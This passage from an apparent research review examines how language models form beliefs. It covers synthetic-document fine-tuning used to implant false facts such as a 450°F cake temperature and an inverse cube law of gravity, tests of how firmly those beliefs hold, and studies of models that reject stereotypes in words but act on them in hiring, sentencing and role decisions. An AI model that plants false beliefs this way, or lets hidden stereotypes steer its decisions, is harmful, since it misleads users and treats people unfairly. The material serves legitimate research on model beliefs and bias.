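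Training a model to output no sentences avoids some of these problems. Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, gave two models 1,000 everyday scenarios with four numbered responses and trained them to output only the number of a depressed response. They did the same for paranoid responses, and trained other versions on healthy ones. The input included the text of the responses, but the training rewarded only the number. After training on healthy responses, Llama 3 8B's most likely continuation of "I feel" was "grateful". After training on depressed ones, it was "tired", followed by "sad" and "nothing".

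They also included a version trained to pick responses that were negative but not typical of either disorder. The table shows the average probability that versions of Qwen 2.5 14B gave to the depressed or paranoid answers on standard questionnaires.

| Training choices | Depressed answers | Paranoid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Depressed | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Paranoid | 0.23 | 0.92 |
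| Negative in general | 0.82 | 0.66 |

Training on generally negative remarks raised both scores, as expected if the model had learned a register, while training on depressed or paranoid remarks mainly raised the corresponding score. Since these questionnaires also asked for numbered answers, part of the effect may be a habit of picking a certain sort of option. It is harder to explain the changed continuations of "I feel" that way. The experiment makes it less likely that Wu and colleagues' result depends on copying sentences, though it doesn't replicate their study.

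### Whether the model or a character holds the belief

None of the behavioural results rules out role play. An actor playing an insecure man will say "I don't know" to questions he could answer, and the model was told in training that it was a person talking with a counsellor. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated the inventory, once with no instruction and once with an instruction to be a helpful assistant. The shift fell to between 44% and 88% of its original size, depending on the model and the setting, but the models still chose the trained belief more often than chance would predict among beliefs of the same valence. Part of the shift therefore persisted across roles, as it would if the network itself held the belief. A harder test would give the model a role that conflicts with the belief, such as a boastful surgeon.

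The researchers also tried stating the belief in the prompt instead of training the model on it. A sentence or short description of what the model believed about itself shifted the choices of all ten models. Prompts also reproduced the behavioural effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model, with both exceptions in Qwen3 8B. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that the behaviour follows from the belief rather than from fine-tuning. Shanahan and colleagues could equally say that both methods set up the same character, and that fine-tuning only makes it harder to get the model out of that character.

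The training replies can't have taught the models that people who think they are incapable also decline to answer questions. A few hundred remarks about late buses and similar events contain almost nothing on the subject, so the models must have learned the connection earlier, most likely in pretraining. Some direct evidence supports this. The researchers used the twelve inventory items about immediate thoughts to estimate how training on each belief had changed a model's internal activations. They then added the same change to the model as it was before this training. This produced 30% to 60% of the shift that training had caused on the other kinds of question, so the original model already responded to the change in roughly the right way.

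The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that pretraining teaches models how an opinion affects what people who hold it say and do than that the models hold the opinion themselves. But by the functional definition, a fine-tuned model that avoids unrelated questions it could answer has at least part of the belief that it is incapable.

### Remarks in ordinary text

GPT-4o wrote all the training replies under instructions to write from one belief, so none of them was a remark made out of habit, like the driver's "Typical, I always get it wrong" when he means nothing by it. GPT-4o's imitation of an insecure person may also be more consistent than the way insecure people actually talk. Ordinary text mixes remarks by people with different opinions of themselves, much as Andreas's encyclopedia mixes three types of author.

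Wu and colleagues' results suggest that conflicting remarks weaken a model's preference for a belief more than neutral remarks do. They replaced between 20% and 80% of the replies for each negative belief, either with neutral replies or with replies from the other two negative beliefs. The preference for the original belief over the other two fell by an average of 6.2 points more when the replacements came from the other beliefs than when they were neutral. A model trained on many people's remarks together should therefore be less likely to adopt any one speaker's opinion of himself.

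The study seems to have no published replication or criticism yet. The researchers plan to release the inventory, the training replies and the scores so others can check the analysis. Six of the ten models had only one training run, and nobody has tested the trained models in long conversations or with evidence against the belief. One could tell an "incapable" model that it had answered its last twenty questions correctly, then see whether it still preferred "I don't know" on the next one. A change in its answers would suggest a belief that responds to evidence, though the praise could also have prompted the model to play someone more confident.

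## Experiments on training models to believe false facts

Wu and colleagues trained models on remarks that revealed what speakers thought of themselves. Other researchers deliberately train models on false claims about the world that the models would normally reject. If a model then relies on such a claim in a task that never mentions it, the researchers can be fairly sure that the new text caused this.

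The main method in these experiments is synthetic document fine-tuning. Researchers use one language model to write thousands of varied documents set in a world where a false claim is true, then train another model to predict their text, as in pretraining. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used this method to implant false claims, then measured their belief depth. One claim was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (about 230°C), when the usual temperature is 350°F (about 180°C).

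### How to implant a claim

For each claim, Slocum and colleagues started with several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences. These details settle questions that the claim alone leaves open, such as whether a year on Earth would still have the same length if gravity followed an inverse cube law. A language model then proposed types of documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, came up with ideas for each type, wrote the documents and revised them once.

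For each claim, the researchers trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts. They put a short marker at the start of every synthetic document and excluded the marker from the loss. Without these precautions, the trained models kept mentioning the claim in answers to unrelated questions.

They implanted 24 claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B.

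| Kind of claim | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts basic knowledge | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Technical and plausible, but false | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| False account of an event before the model's training data ended | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights in August 2022 |
| False account of a later event | 5 | The US tariffs announced in April 2025 never took effect |

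The cake claim belongs to the first group.

The researchers compared document training with two methods that take less compute, prompting and direct editing. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 instructions to convince the model of the claim and kept the most effective one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes the weights in one part of the network so that the model associates a subject with a different object. For example, an edit could make the model associate the best temperature for baking a cake with 450°F instead of 350°F.

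### Using the claim without being asked about it

To test generality, Slocum and colleagues set tasks in which the claim matters but the prompt doesn't mention it. They asked models to write software for a smart oven, describe temperature-related safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Claude judged whether each answer fit the false claim or the true one, and the researchers excluded ambiguous answers.

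Prompted models and document-trained models used the false claims in most of these tasks, though less reliably in practical tasks when the claim contradicted basic knowledge. Directly edited models mostly didn't use them. Editing often changed one consequence of a claim and left the others unchanged.

The documents were all in English, but the trained models gave the false answer just as often when the researchers asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean. That makes it unlikely that the models had learned only which English words go together.

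A claim can appear in a model's reasoning without affecting its conclusion. Another of the 24 claims was that financial traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. The researchers asked the models to estimate the annual tuition income of graduate programmes in the north-eastern United States that combine psychology with finance. In the published example, the document-trained model cited the claim as a reason for the programmes' growth and estimated $66 million. The prompted model also cited it, but estimated only $23 million. The edited model didn't use the claim and estimated $23.4 million. These are single answers, so the gap between the first estimate and the others could be chance, but they show why it helps to check the final number as well as the explanation.

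A belief should also affect related beliefs and leave unrelated ones unchanged. *What happens when you train models on false facts* used probes to check this. After document training, a 3-billion-parameter model's related beliefs changed in the expected direction, but its unrelated beliefs changed too. An 8-billion-parameter model's unrelated beliefs were more stable, but its related beliefs didn't always change much.

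### Keeping the claim under pressure

The difference between prompting and document training appeared when Slocum and colleagues challenged the models. They told a model that it had just been trained on a false claim and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a passage containing the claim, and had Claude argue against the claim over four turns.

The warning made prompted models much less likely to give the false answer, but document-trained models only slightly less likely. After the warning, the prompted model correctly answered that Kansas voters had rejected the abortion amendment, while the document-trained model still answered that it had passed by 52% to 48%. In the debates, document-trained models mostly kept to the false claim and often supported it with details from the documents, whereas prompted models often dropped it.

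More reasoning made little difference. The researchers implanted six of the claims in Qwen3 32B and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. In one case, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still ended with 450°F. The model switched positions partway through its reasoning at most about 10% of the time. Slocum and colleagues suggest that models may not have learned to use extra reasoning to question their own beliefs, so future models might do better.

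To test whether the document-trained model was only pretending to believe the claim, the researchers instructed an ordinary model to pretend that the claim was true. The pretending model gave the false answer to most ordinary questions. The researchers then described situations in which a wrong answer would cause real harm. For the technical claims and the earlier events, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the document-trained model did. This suggests that the document-trained model wasn't just pretending.

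Document-trained models gave the false answer far less often when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true facts. But when the search returned the false account, the untrained model adopted it about as readily, even though it had previously given the right answer. The models seem to defer to search results in general, so a model changing its answer after a search is weak evidence that its implanted belief was shallow.

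### Resemblance to known truths

Slocum and colleagues also trained a truth probe on 200 ordinary statements and applied it to the implanted claims. After either prompting or document training, the probe mostly classified the false claim as true and the correct one as false, except for the least plausible claims. This result isn't enough to show a lasting belief, because it also appeared in prompted models, which abandoned the claims under pressure.

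The researchers therefore made the test harder. They used documents to implant 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics about which they implanted nothing. They trained each probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 topics, then tested it on the remaining one. The probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

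This is weaker evidence for the later events than it seems. The model had learned nothing about them that the false versions could contradict, and the researchers had chosen surprising real events, so the false versions were often more plausible to the model even before this training.

A successful probe also does not show that the model disbelieves a claim. The probe relied partly on how normal or conventional a statement sounded. The synthetic documents contained far more words expressing surprise than web text does, and the probe may have been detecting this quirk of the writing.

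### A claim the model uses and also rejects

A claim's prior plausibility strongly affected the result. Before training the model on the false claims, the researchers gave it multiple-choice questions and measured the probability it assigned to the false options. That probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted much less.

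The gravity claim produced the clearest split in the model's behaviour. Under Newton's inverse square law, doubling the distance between two objects reduces the gravitational force between them to a quarter. Under an inverse cube law, the force would fall to an eighth. After training on documents that stated the cubic law, the model used the cubic formula to solve physics problems. The training also changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked the same model to criticise a text stating the cubic law, it could identify the law as false.

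On the functional definition, the model has part of the belief. It uses the claim in calculations that nobody has asked it to question, but not when looking for mistakes. On the attribution view, this is because a request for criticism calls for the words of a physics teacher, who would know the correct law. However, people can also rely on a formula for years and notice what is wrong with it only when they proofread someone else's work. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which repeats some earlier experiments with this method, argues that models have "a collection of belief-like behavioral tendencies" rather than crisp beliefs that researchers can easily check. The gravity result fits that description better than it fits a simple yes or no about whether the model believes the law.

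### Why consistency and variety mattered more than credibility

Slocum and colleagues varied the documents to find out what made them effective. They started with poor ones that contradicted the background description in places, stated the claim vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Claude then revised them with different aims. Making the documents consistent and stating the claim directly helped a great deal, while making them more realistic helped much less.

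The apparent authority of the sources hardly mattered. Documents that cited real, well-known people and institutions worked about as well as documents that cited invented but believable ones, or documents with no signs of credibility at all. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

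To test the effect of variety, the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the same background description. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions roughly as well as models trained on varied documents, but were much less likely to use the claim in indirect tasks.

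The training objective may explain why, since a model can predict paraphrases of one description by learning only that "450" follows certain words about cakes. Predicting recipes, oven manuals and bakery budgets as well is easier if the model changes whatever it uses to work out how hot an oven should be for cakes. The same reasoning may explain why credibility made no difference. If every document gives the same temperature, knowing who wrote it doesn't help to predict the next number. Knowing the source is useful in ordinary text, where sources disagree. Slocum and colleagues' result may therefore not apply to a mixed corpus, and they cite earlier work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues in which models learned more from sources that had proved reliable.

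Opinions that people repeat in one fixed form may therefore affect models differently from those that come up in many settings. "Opposites attract" is usually repeated in almost the same words, much like the paraphrases, which taught models an answer without making them use it widely. The knuckle claim can come up in a parent's warning, a patient's question or advice to a pianist. That variety should help a model apply the claim, but many people who mention it are saying it is false.

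### Documents that say the claim is false

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a denial stops a model from learning a claim. They put a notice at the top of every synthetic document saying that someone had written it to make language models believe something false. In another version, they also listed the false details. The notices reduced the model's belief in claims that contradict basic knowledge, but had little or no effect on its belief in more plausible ones. When asked directly, the model could recognise that the documents were untrustworthy, but this barely affected what it learned from them.

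This result is hard to explain on the attribution view. If a model keeps track of who says what, it should learn that documents with such a notice go on to make the false claim, and its answers elsewhere should not change. Instead, the model gave the false answer even when there was no notice.

Slocum and colleagues did find a way to train a model on false facts without changing its ordinary answers. They began each training conversation with an instruction saying that the facts were false but that the assistant had to pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction for the test, the model went back to giving the correct answers. They suggest that the training had changed only how the model plays a role. The same kind of instruction at the top of a document, instead of a conversation, weakened the effect of the training but didn't eliminate it. Models can therefore learn a claim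 as part of a role, but they don't reliably do so just because a text carries a warning.

The documents in this experiment begin with the notice, followed by about 500 tokens of confident assertion. An article that calls the knuckle claim a myth usually goes on to explain what is wrong with it, so the model also trains on text that supports the denial. The experiment therefore doesn't show that articles debunking a myth spread it.

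The form of the denial may also matter. In a post on the forum LessWrong, the user gabeorosan describes fine-tuning experiments in which a plain statement that the document was false had little effect. Attributing the document to a known fiction author, or adding a credible expert's denial, made the model much less likely to adopt the claim. Gabeorosan suggests that models have seen more framings like these in ordinary text. The experiments are informal and by one person, but they fit the idea that information about a source becomes useful when sources conflict.

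### False facts in the prompt

Document training requires a new training run for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would treat as true any claim placed between special tags in its prompt. They trained versions of Qwen3 8B on documents about up to 10,000 false claims from a bank of 10,280, with each document placed after a prompt containing its claim. They then tested these versions on claims left out of training.

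One test claim was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. To see whether the model used this claim, the researchers asked it to plan a visit to Canada's capital and to estimate the city's height above sea level. They counted an answer as a success only if it was consistent with the claim and did not cite the prompt as its source.

On simple questions, the original model succeeded 9% of the time. It often went along with the claim but almost always said where the claim came from. The model succeeded on new claims 65% of the time after training on 100 claims, and 86% of the time after training on 10,000. The number of claims mattered more than the number of documents about each. In a smaller experiment with 40 claims, raising the number of documents per claim from 100 to 500 increased the success rate only from 28% to 32%.

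Under pushback, the new model stuck to claims more firmly than the original model with the same prompt, but less firmly than models trained on documents about a single claim. In the test, a user asked about the claim, then asked whether the model was sure, and finally said that authoritative references stated the opposite. An attempt succeeded only if the model asserted the claim at both the start and the end. Further training that rewarded the new model for using claims without citing the prompt narrowed the gap with the single-claim models but didn't close it.

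Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs that the model internally represented the claims as false. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates how an activation partway through the network would affect the model's final output and translates it into words, to measure how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" came up. In the original model, these words came up much more with a false claim between the tags than with no claim at all. In the trained model, they came up no more for a false claim than for a true one. The same was true of models trained on documents about one claim when they were tested on that claim, but other false claims still brought up these words.

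The lens is better at ruling out that the model keeps flagging the claim as false while repeating it than at showing that the model believes it. A reader absorbed in a novel doesn't keep thinking that each sentence is false, but doesn't believe the novel either. The extra training also complicates the interpretation, because it penalised any mention of the prompt, even in the model's reasoning. Sutradhar and Roger point out that this could have taught the model to stop mentioning the source without making it believe the claim more.

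The researchers chose their training settings so that the model would adopt a claim only when it appeared between the tags. The same network can therefore treat New York as Canada's capital in one conversation and Ottawa as the capital in the next. If there is a belief about New York, it belongs to the conversation rather than the network, as Goldstein and Levinstein's idea of separate agents would suggest.

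Models trained on a single claim also lost much of their ability to tell real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts, while the model trained on many tagged claims kept most of it. Sutradhar and Roger measured this ability by how much higher a probability of being real a model gave to real things than to fictional ones. Some of what looks like belief in the implanted claim may therefore come from a reduced ability to tell what is real.

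### Concentrated training and ordinary reading

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences (2025)* found another sign that these models are unusual. The researchers compared each model's activations before and after fine-tuning on the first five tokens of random web texts unrelated to the training topic. The differences still revealed the topic. In a small model trained on false claims about baking, they corresponded to words such as "culinary". When the researchers amplified the difference and added it to the model's activations, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about a method for baking cakes.

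An automated investigator that could see these traces was over 30 times better at identifying the details of the training than one that could only chat with the models. The paper suggests that the traces come from a form of overfitting, in which the model learns to predict the same topic everywhere because all the training texts share it. Mixing in unrelated text removed most of the traces, though it sometimes made the model learn the intended claim less well. Slocum and colleagues mixed in web text, but their models still mentioned the implanted topics somewhat more often than the original model did.

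Factual claims may also be easier to implant than opinions. Slocum and colleagues tested only isolated facts, not values or whole systems of belief. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative opinions. The models' political answers shifted less on questions further from the training topics, although the training still affected their results on a separate test for gender bias.

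The training in all these experiments differs greatly from the way a model is exposed to popular opinions in pretraining. Half of the documents in Slocum and colleagues' training mix supported one claim, and none argued against it. No later training followed that could weaken the effect. In pretraining, a model might process the knuckle claim in a parenting forum and later a denial in a medical article, with a vast amount of unrelated text in between.

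In one respect, though, pretraining makes a false claim easier to learn. Fine-tuning has to override what the model has already learned about cakes or gravity, whereas a model early in pretraining has learned nothing about either. Slocum and colleagues found that false answers usually began to appear after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. A popular misconception could easily appear in that many web pages, but the threshold may be very different when the pages disagree and the model has no prior belief. Researchers could measure this threshold by adding invented claims to a pretraining corpus, varying how many documents assert and deny each one, and giving the finished model the same tests of belief depth.

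## Opinions that models reject in words but follow in decisions

Developers fine-tune chatbots to reject social stereotypes, and the chatbots' answers to direct questions suggest that this has largely worked. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagreed that women are bad at managing people. The paper also reports that when GPT-4 had to assign a young husband and wife one workshop each to lead, on weddings or on management, it tended to give the wedding workshop to the wife.

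GPT-4 may have learned the stereotype in pretraining, and fine-tuning may have changed only its answers to direct questions. Or it may never have held the opinion, and its choice may reflect information about who usually leads such workshops. The same doubt applies to other common opinions. A model fine-tuned to deny that cracking knuckles causes arthritis might still give advice that assumes it does.

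### Associations in word statistics

Researchers first looked for stereotypes in text with a method based on the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists introduced in 1998. The test measures how quickly people sort words. They might press one key for both flowers and pleasant words and another for both insects and unpleasant words, then repeat the task with the pairing reversed. People are much faster with the first pairing, which suggests that they associate flowers with pleasant things.

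Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, found the same associations in word statistics. Science published a revised version of the paper in 2017. They used word embeddings that other researchers had computed from 840 billion tokens of web text. Words that appear in similar company get similar lists of numbers. The association of a word w with pleasantness is

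s(w) = average similarity of w to pleasant words − average similarity of w to unpleasant words

To compare flowers with insects, they subtracted the average s for insects from the average for flowers, then divided by the standard deviation of s across all the flower and insect words. If flowers averaged 0.10, insects averaged −0.05 and the standard deviation were 0.10, the result would be 1.5, out of a maximum possible value of 2.

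The result for flowers and insects was 1.50, compared with 1.35 for people. Names common among European Americans were closer to pleasant words than names common among African Americans (1.41, compared with 1.17 for people). Men's names were closer to career words and women's names to family words (1.81, compared with 0.72). The associations run in the same direction in each pair, but the figures can't be used to compare their strength, because the first describes differences between words and the second describes people's reaction times.

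Some of these associations reflect facts. Across 50 occupations, the strength of the association between an occupation's name and women had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of American workers in that occupation who were women. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects that the measure also mixes explicit and implicit bias. The objection is fair, since people write both openly prejudiced sentences and sentences that reveal an association by accident. An embedding makes no decisions, so it can't endorse an opinion in the functional sense. But the result shows that a system can pick up a stereotype from text in which few people state it.

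### What the same tests show about people

Psychologists disagree about what the human test measures. The traditional interpretation is that it reveals attitudes people are unwilling or unable to report. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) describes an alternative that has gained support over the last decade. In this account, people automatically keep track of which things occur together, so a stereotype they often encounter comes to mind easily whether or not they believe it.

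Evidence from words with no social meaning supports the alternative. "Cause" often appears near words such as "damage" and "illness", and "restore" near words such as "peace" and "health". People rate both words as neutral but show a negative association with "cause" and a positive one with "restore". The negative association probably reflects how "cause" is used rather than a hidden disapproval of causes.

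Evidence on whether the scores predict behaviour is mixed. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues mention an experiment in which people's scores didn't predict how well they cooperated. Bai and colleagues accept that the question is open for both people and models. An association is therefore weak evidence of endorsement unless it also affects decisions.

### From word associations to decisions

Bai and colleagues tested eight fine-tuned models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. In the association task, a model received a shuffled list of words and had to write one of two labels after each. Given seven sciences and seven humanities subjects, GPT-4 wrote "boy" after five of the sciences and "girl" after five of the humanities. The score is the share of sciences labelled "boy" plus the share of humanities labelled "girl", minus one, or 5/7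 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. The score is 0 for an even split and 1 for a completely stereotypical one. With the labels "black" and "white", GPT-4 scored 1, because it wrote "white" after all eight positive words and "black" after all eight negative ones.

In the decision task, the model wrote short profiles of two people and then assigned each a role. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend the Black candidate for a secretarial job and the White candidate for an executive one. On average, the models showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes in each task, though the bias was weaker in decisions. Yet GPT-4 had correctly answered 98% of the time that there was not enough information when given ambiguous questions from an existing benchmark.

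These decisions are better evidence of endorsement than the associations, because the model was giving advice in its own role. But the task forced it to compare two people it knew very little about. If it had learned only that slightly more women than men lead wedding workshops, and it always picked the likelier arrangement, it would choose the wife every time. A small difference in frequency would then look like a strong opinion. GPT-4 showed less bias when the researchers asked it yes-or-no questions about one person at a time. It approved of female students studying science 91% of the time and humanities 100% of the time. Employers do compare candidates, though, so a model that always favored the same group when candidates seemed equal would discriminate, whatever the reason.

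The researchers also had GPT-4 do both tasks in a single prompt. When the association score was one point higher, the odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high. This doesn't establish that the association caused the decision, since the model may have made its second answer consistent with its first.

The words "black" and "white" also name colours, which further complicates their results. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after fine-tuning. They asked each version whether it agreed that "black" was related to things such as guilt or weapons, and separately had it match the words itself.

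| Task | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the stereotype when asked | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Matched "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% |

An unbiased model would score about 50% on the matching task. When the researchers replaced the two words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the fine-tuned model made the stereotypical match only 38.5% of the time. When they made it clear that the words meant colours, the figure was 93.6%, almost the same as with no explanation.

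Sun and colleagues concluded that the fine-tuned model treated "black" as a colour and so didn't apply what it had learned about avoiding racial stereotypes. They tested this in a smaller version of Llama 3 by replacing its activations for "black" and "white" with activations from the phrase "Race: black and white". Stereotypical matches fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

So part of the score that looks like racial prejudice may reflect a view of colours. Fine-tuning changed how the model interpreted an ambiguous word as well as its stated opinions. But the model avoided the stereotype mainly when it identified the subject as race. We would expect this if fine-tuning had taught it when to suppress the stereotype rather than removing it.

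### The same remark in two dialects

Researchers can also suggest a speaker's race without naming it. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, 2024) gave twelve models tweets in African American English and in Standardized American English. In one of their two sets, each tweet appeared in both dialects with the same meaning. For example, one version began "I be so happy" and the other "I am so happy". They inserted each tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how likely various adjectives were to come next.

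*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, the preprint of the study, lists the adjectives that each model favoured most. When asked about African Americans directly, GPT-4 favoured "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For speakers of African American English, it favoured "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

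The models also assigned less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, they chose conviction 68.7% of the time when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standardized American English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose a death sentence 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for Standardized American English. After further tests with Appalachian English and garbled text, Hofmann and colleagues concluded that a general bias against dialects or errors couldn't explain the results.

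Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. They used people's ratings of how favourable each adjective is, from −2 to 2. For direct questions about African Americans, the average rating of the top adjectives rose from 0.22 with GPT-3 to 1.05 with GPT-3.5. For African American English, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common datasets for this kind of training contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of African American English and Standard American English equally.

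This before-and-after comparison is the best evidence that fine-tuning can change what a model says about a group while leaving a learned stereotype in place. But fine-tuning doesn't always leave such biases in place. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models favoured their own group and disparaged others, but only some of the fine-tuned ones did. This difference appeared even though the prompts didn't ask for an opinion of any group.

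The dialect results also don't show whether the stereotype is the model's own opinion or its prediction of other people's. A model given a prompt that begins "a person who says" may continue it as a typical writer would. Likewise, the probability it assigns to a conviction could be a forecast of what a court would do. Human listeners in an earlier experiment judged a man giving an alibi to be more criminal when he used African American English, so a model that predicted prejudice in jurors could produce the same gap without sharing their prejudice.

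One finding counts against the simplest version of this explanation. The adjectives the models associated with the dialect agreed best with the stereotypes Americans reported to researchers in 1933 and worst with those reported in 2012, and they were more negative than either set of stereotypes. A model that only reproduced what Americans now say about African Americans should have matched the later survey. But the models could have been reproducing what people write rather than what they tell researchers, and web text includes parodies that mock the dialect.

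### Choices made for simulated people

Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, found an even wider gap between words and choices. They had models write descriptions of invented people, then make decisions as those people. Each person had a stated gender, race or political ideology and faced one of four choices: whether to leave home before a possible flood, whether to join a protest against official advice, whether to share a negative article about an opposing candidate, or whether to train as an astronaut rather than a plumber. This gave twelve combinations of kind of identity and choice.

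For the direct questions, the researchers told the model what someone had decided and asked which group that person most likely belonged to, with "unknown" as an option. They measured bias in each case as the largest difference between groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how many of the twelve cases had a statistically significant difference, with the average difference in brackets.

| Model | Direct questions | Choices as simulated people |
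|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 12 (0.81) | 2 (0.07) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9 (0.74) | 10 (0.55) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0 (0.00) | 9 (0.51) |
| GPT-4o | 1 (0.08) | 11 (0.55) |

GPT-3 openly stated opinions that newer models reject, but those opinions hardly affected its choices, which suggests it didn't hold them. Li and colleagues explain that most of the people GPT-3 simulated made the same choice whatever their description. The opinions may affect newer models' choices simply because these models are better at simulating different people, not because they hold opinions that they no longer state.

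The method also includes the expected behaviour in the role the model plays. Before the flood decision, for example, the model had to describe how likely that character would be to evacuate. When the researchers left out that instruction, GPT-4o's differences by gender and race in the flood scenario disappeared.

The choices partly matched what real people do. Li and colleagues found six differences between groups that earlier research supports well, such as women evacuating more often than men, and GPT-4o's choices showed all six in the same direction. But the size of the differences was often implausible. Of 100 simulated Asian people, 99 followed the advice not to protest, while none of the simulated Black or Native American people did. GPT-4o's overall evacuation rates were also inconsistent. Simulated people described by gender evacuated 73% of the time on average, but those described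 by political ideology evacuated only 39%, even though any real person could be described either way.

These attributions are exaggerated and sometimes inconsistent, but they are still attributions. A novelist who gives all her conservative characters the same job has a crude picture of conservatives, and readers can fairly criticise it. But only a decision of her own, such as whom to hire, would show that she treats real conservatives that way.

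### Results from newer models

The gap between direct and indirect tests persists in more recent models. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) tested seven, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They often refused direct questions but rarely refused indirect ones, which the paper interprets as a sign that fine-tuning suppresses bias. The gap also appeared in sentence-completion tasks that didn't force a choice between two groups. However, a refusal shows only that the model treats a question as sensitive, since a model with no prejudice could learn to refuse the same questions.

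*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) indicates a person's group through typical characteristics instead of naming it. When the text gave enough information to answer the question, the commercial models tested answered accurately and showed almost no bias. When it didn't, they had more trouble declining to answer. This suggests these models use stereotypes mainly to fill gaps, though many people who believe a stereotype also set it aside when they know the facts about someone.

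A high association score can be hard to interpret. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), models matched names with words from Standard Dutch and from Straattaal, a way of speaking that developed among people of several ethnic backgrounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80 for matching Straattaal with names linked to a migration background. Naming the groups openly raised the scores, in some models almost to the maximum of 1, whereas it should have lowered them if fine-tuning had taught the models to hide the association whenever ethnicity came up. The models may have treated the task as a question about who speaks Straattaal and given their best guess.

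Many recent models reason in writing before they answer. Apsel and Jones measured the effect of this reasoning with Bai and colleagues' association task, using the fifteen stereotypes for which the original study had found consistent bias.

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
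| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The first row compares two different OpenAI models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference, but Claude Opus 4.1 was tested both with and without reasoning. Apsel and Jones found that reasoning did not make models less likely to link words like "cause" with unpleasant words, which suggests that it does not weaken associations in general. Reasoning also had little effect on stereotypes about skin tone and weight, whose key words, such as "dark" and "fat", have common meanings unrelated to people. It had the most effect on the link between race and guilt, which is easy to recognise as a stereotype. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that a model has to recognise a social stereotype before it corrects for it.

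The answer that better reflects the model's opinion is the one that carries over to its other behaviour. If a model reasons before recommending someone for a job, the association it would have given without reasoning may not affect the recommendation. Apsel and Jones tested only associations, so their results don't show whether those associations affect decisions like this one.

### Whether the words and the decision concern the same claim

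Before we say that a model's decisions follow an opinion it rejects in words, we need to know that they rest on that same opinion. GPT-4 rejects "Women are bad at managing people", which is a claim about ability. Giving the management workshop to the husband could rest on a different claim, that men lead such workshops more often. Someone can believe this and still think that women manage just as well. If she assigns work on that basis, she treats women unfairly, but she isn't hiding a low opinion of their ability.

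Researchers could separate the two claims by giving a model the records of two equally successful managers, Julia and Ben, and asking in separate conversations how well each one's team will do next year. A lower forecast for Julia would suggest that the model relies on the claim about ability. If the forecasts were equal but the model still tended to give Ben the workshop, that would suggest it was following custom. Running the same test before and after fine-tuning would show whether the training had changed the forecast or only the model's answer to the direct question.

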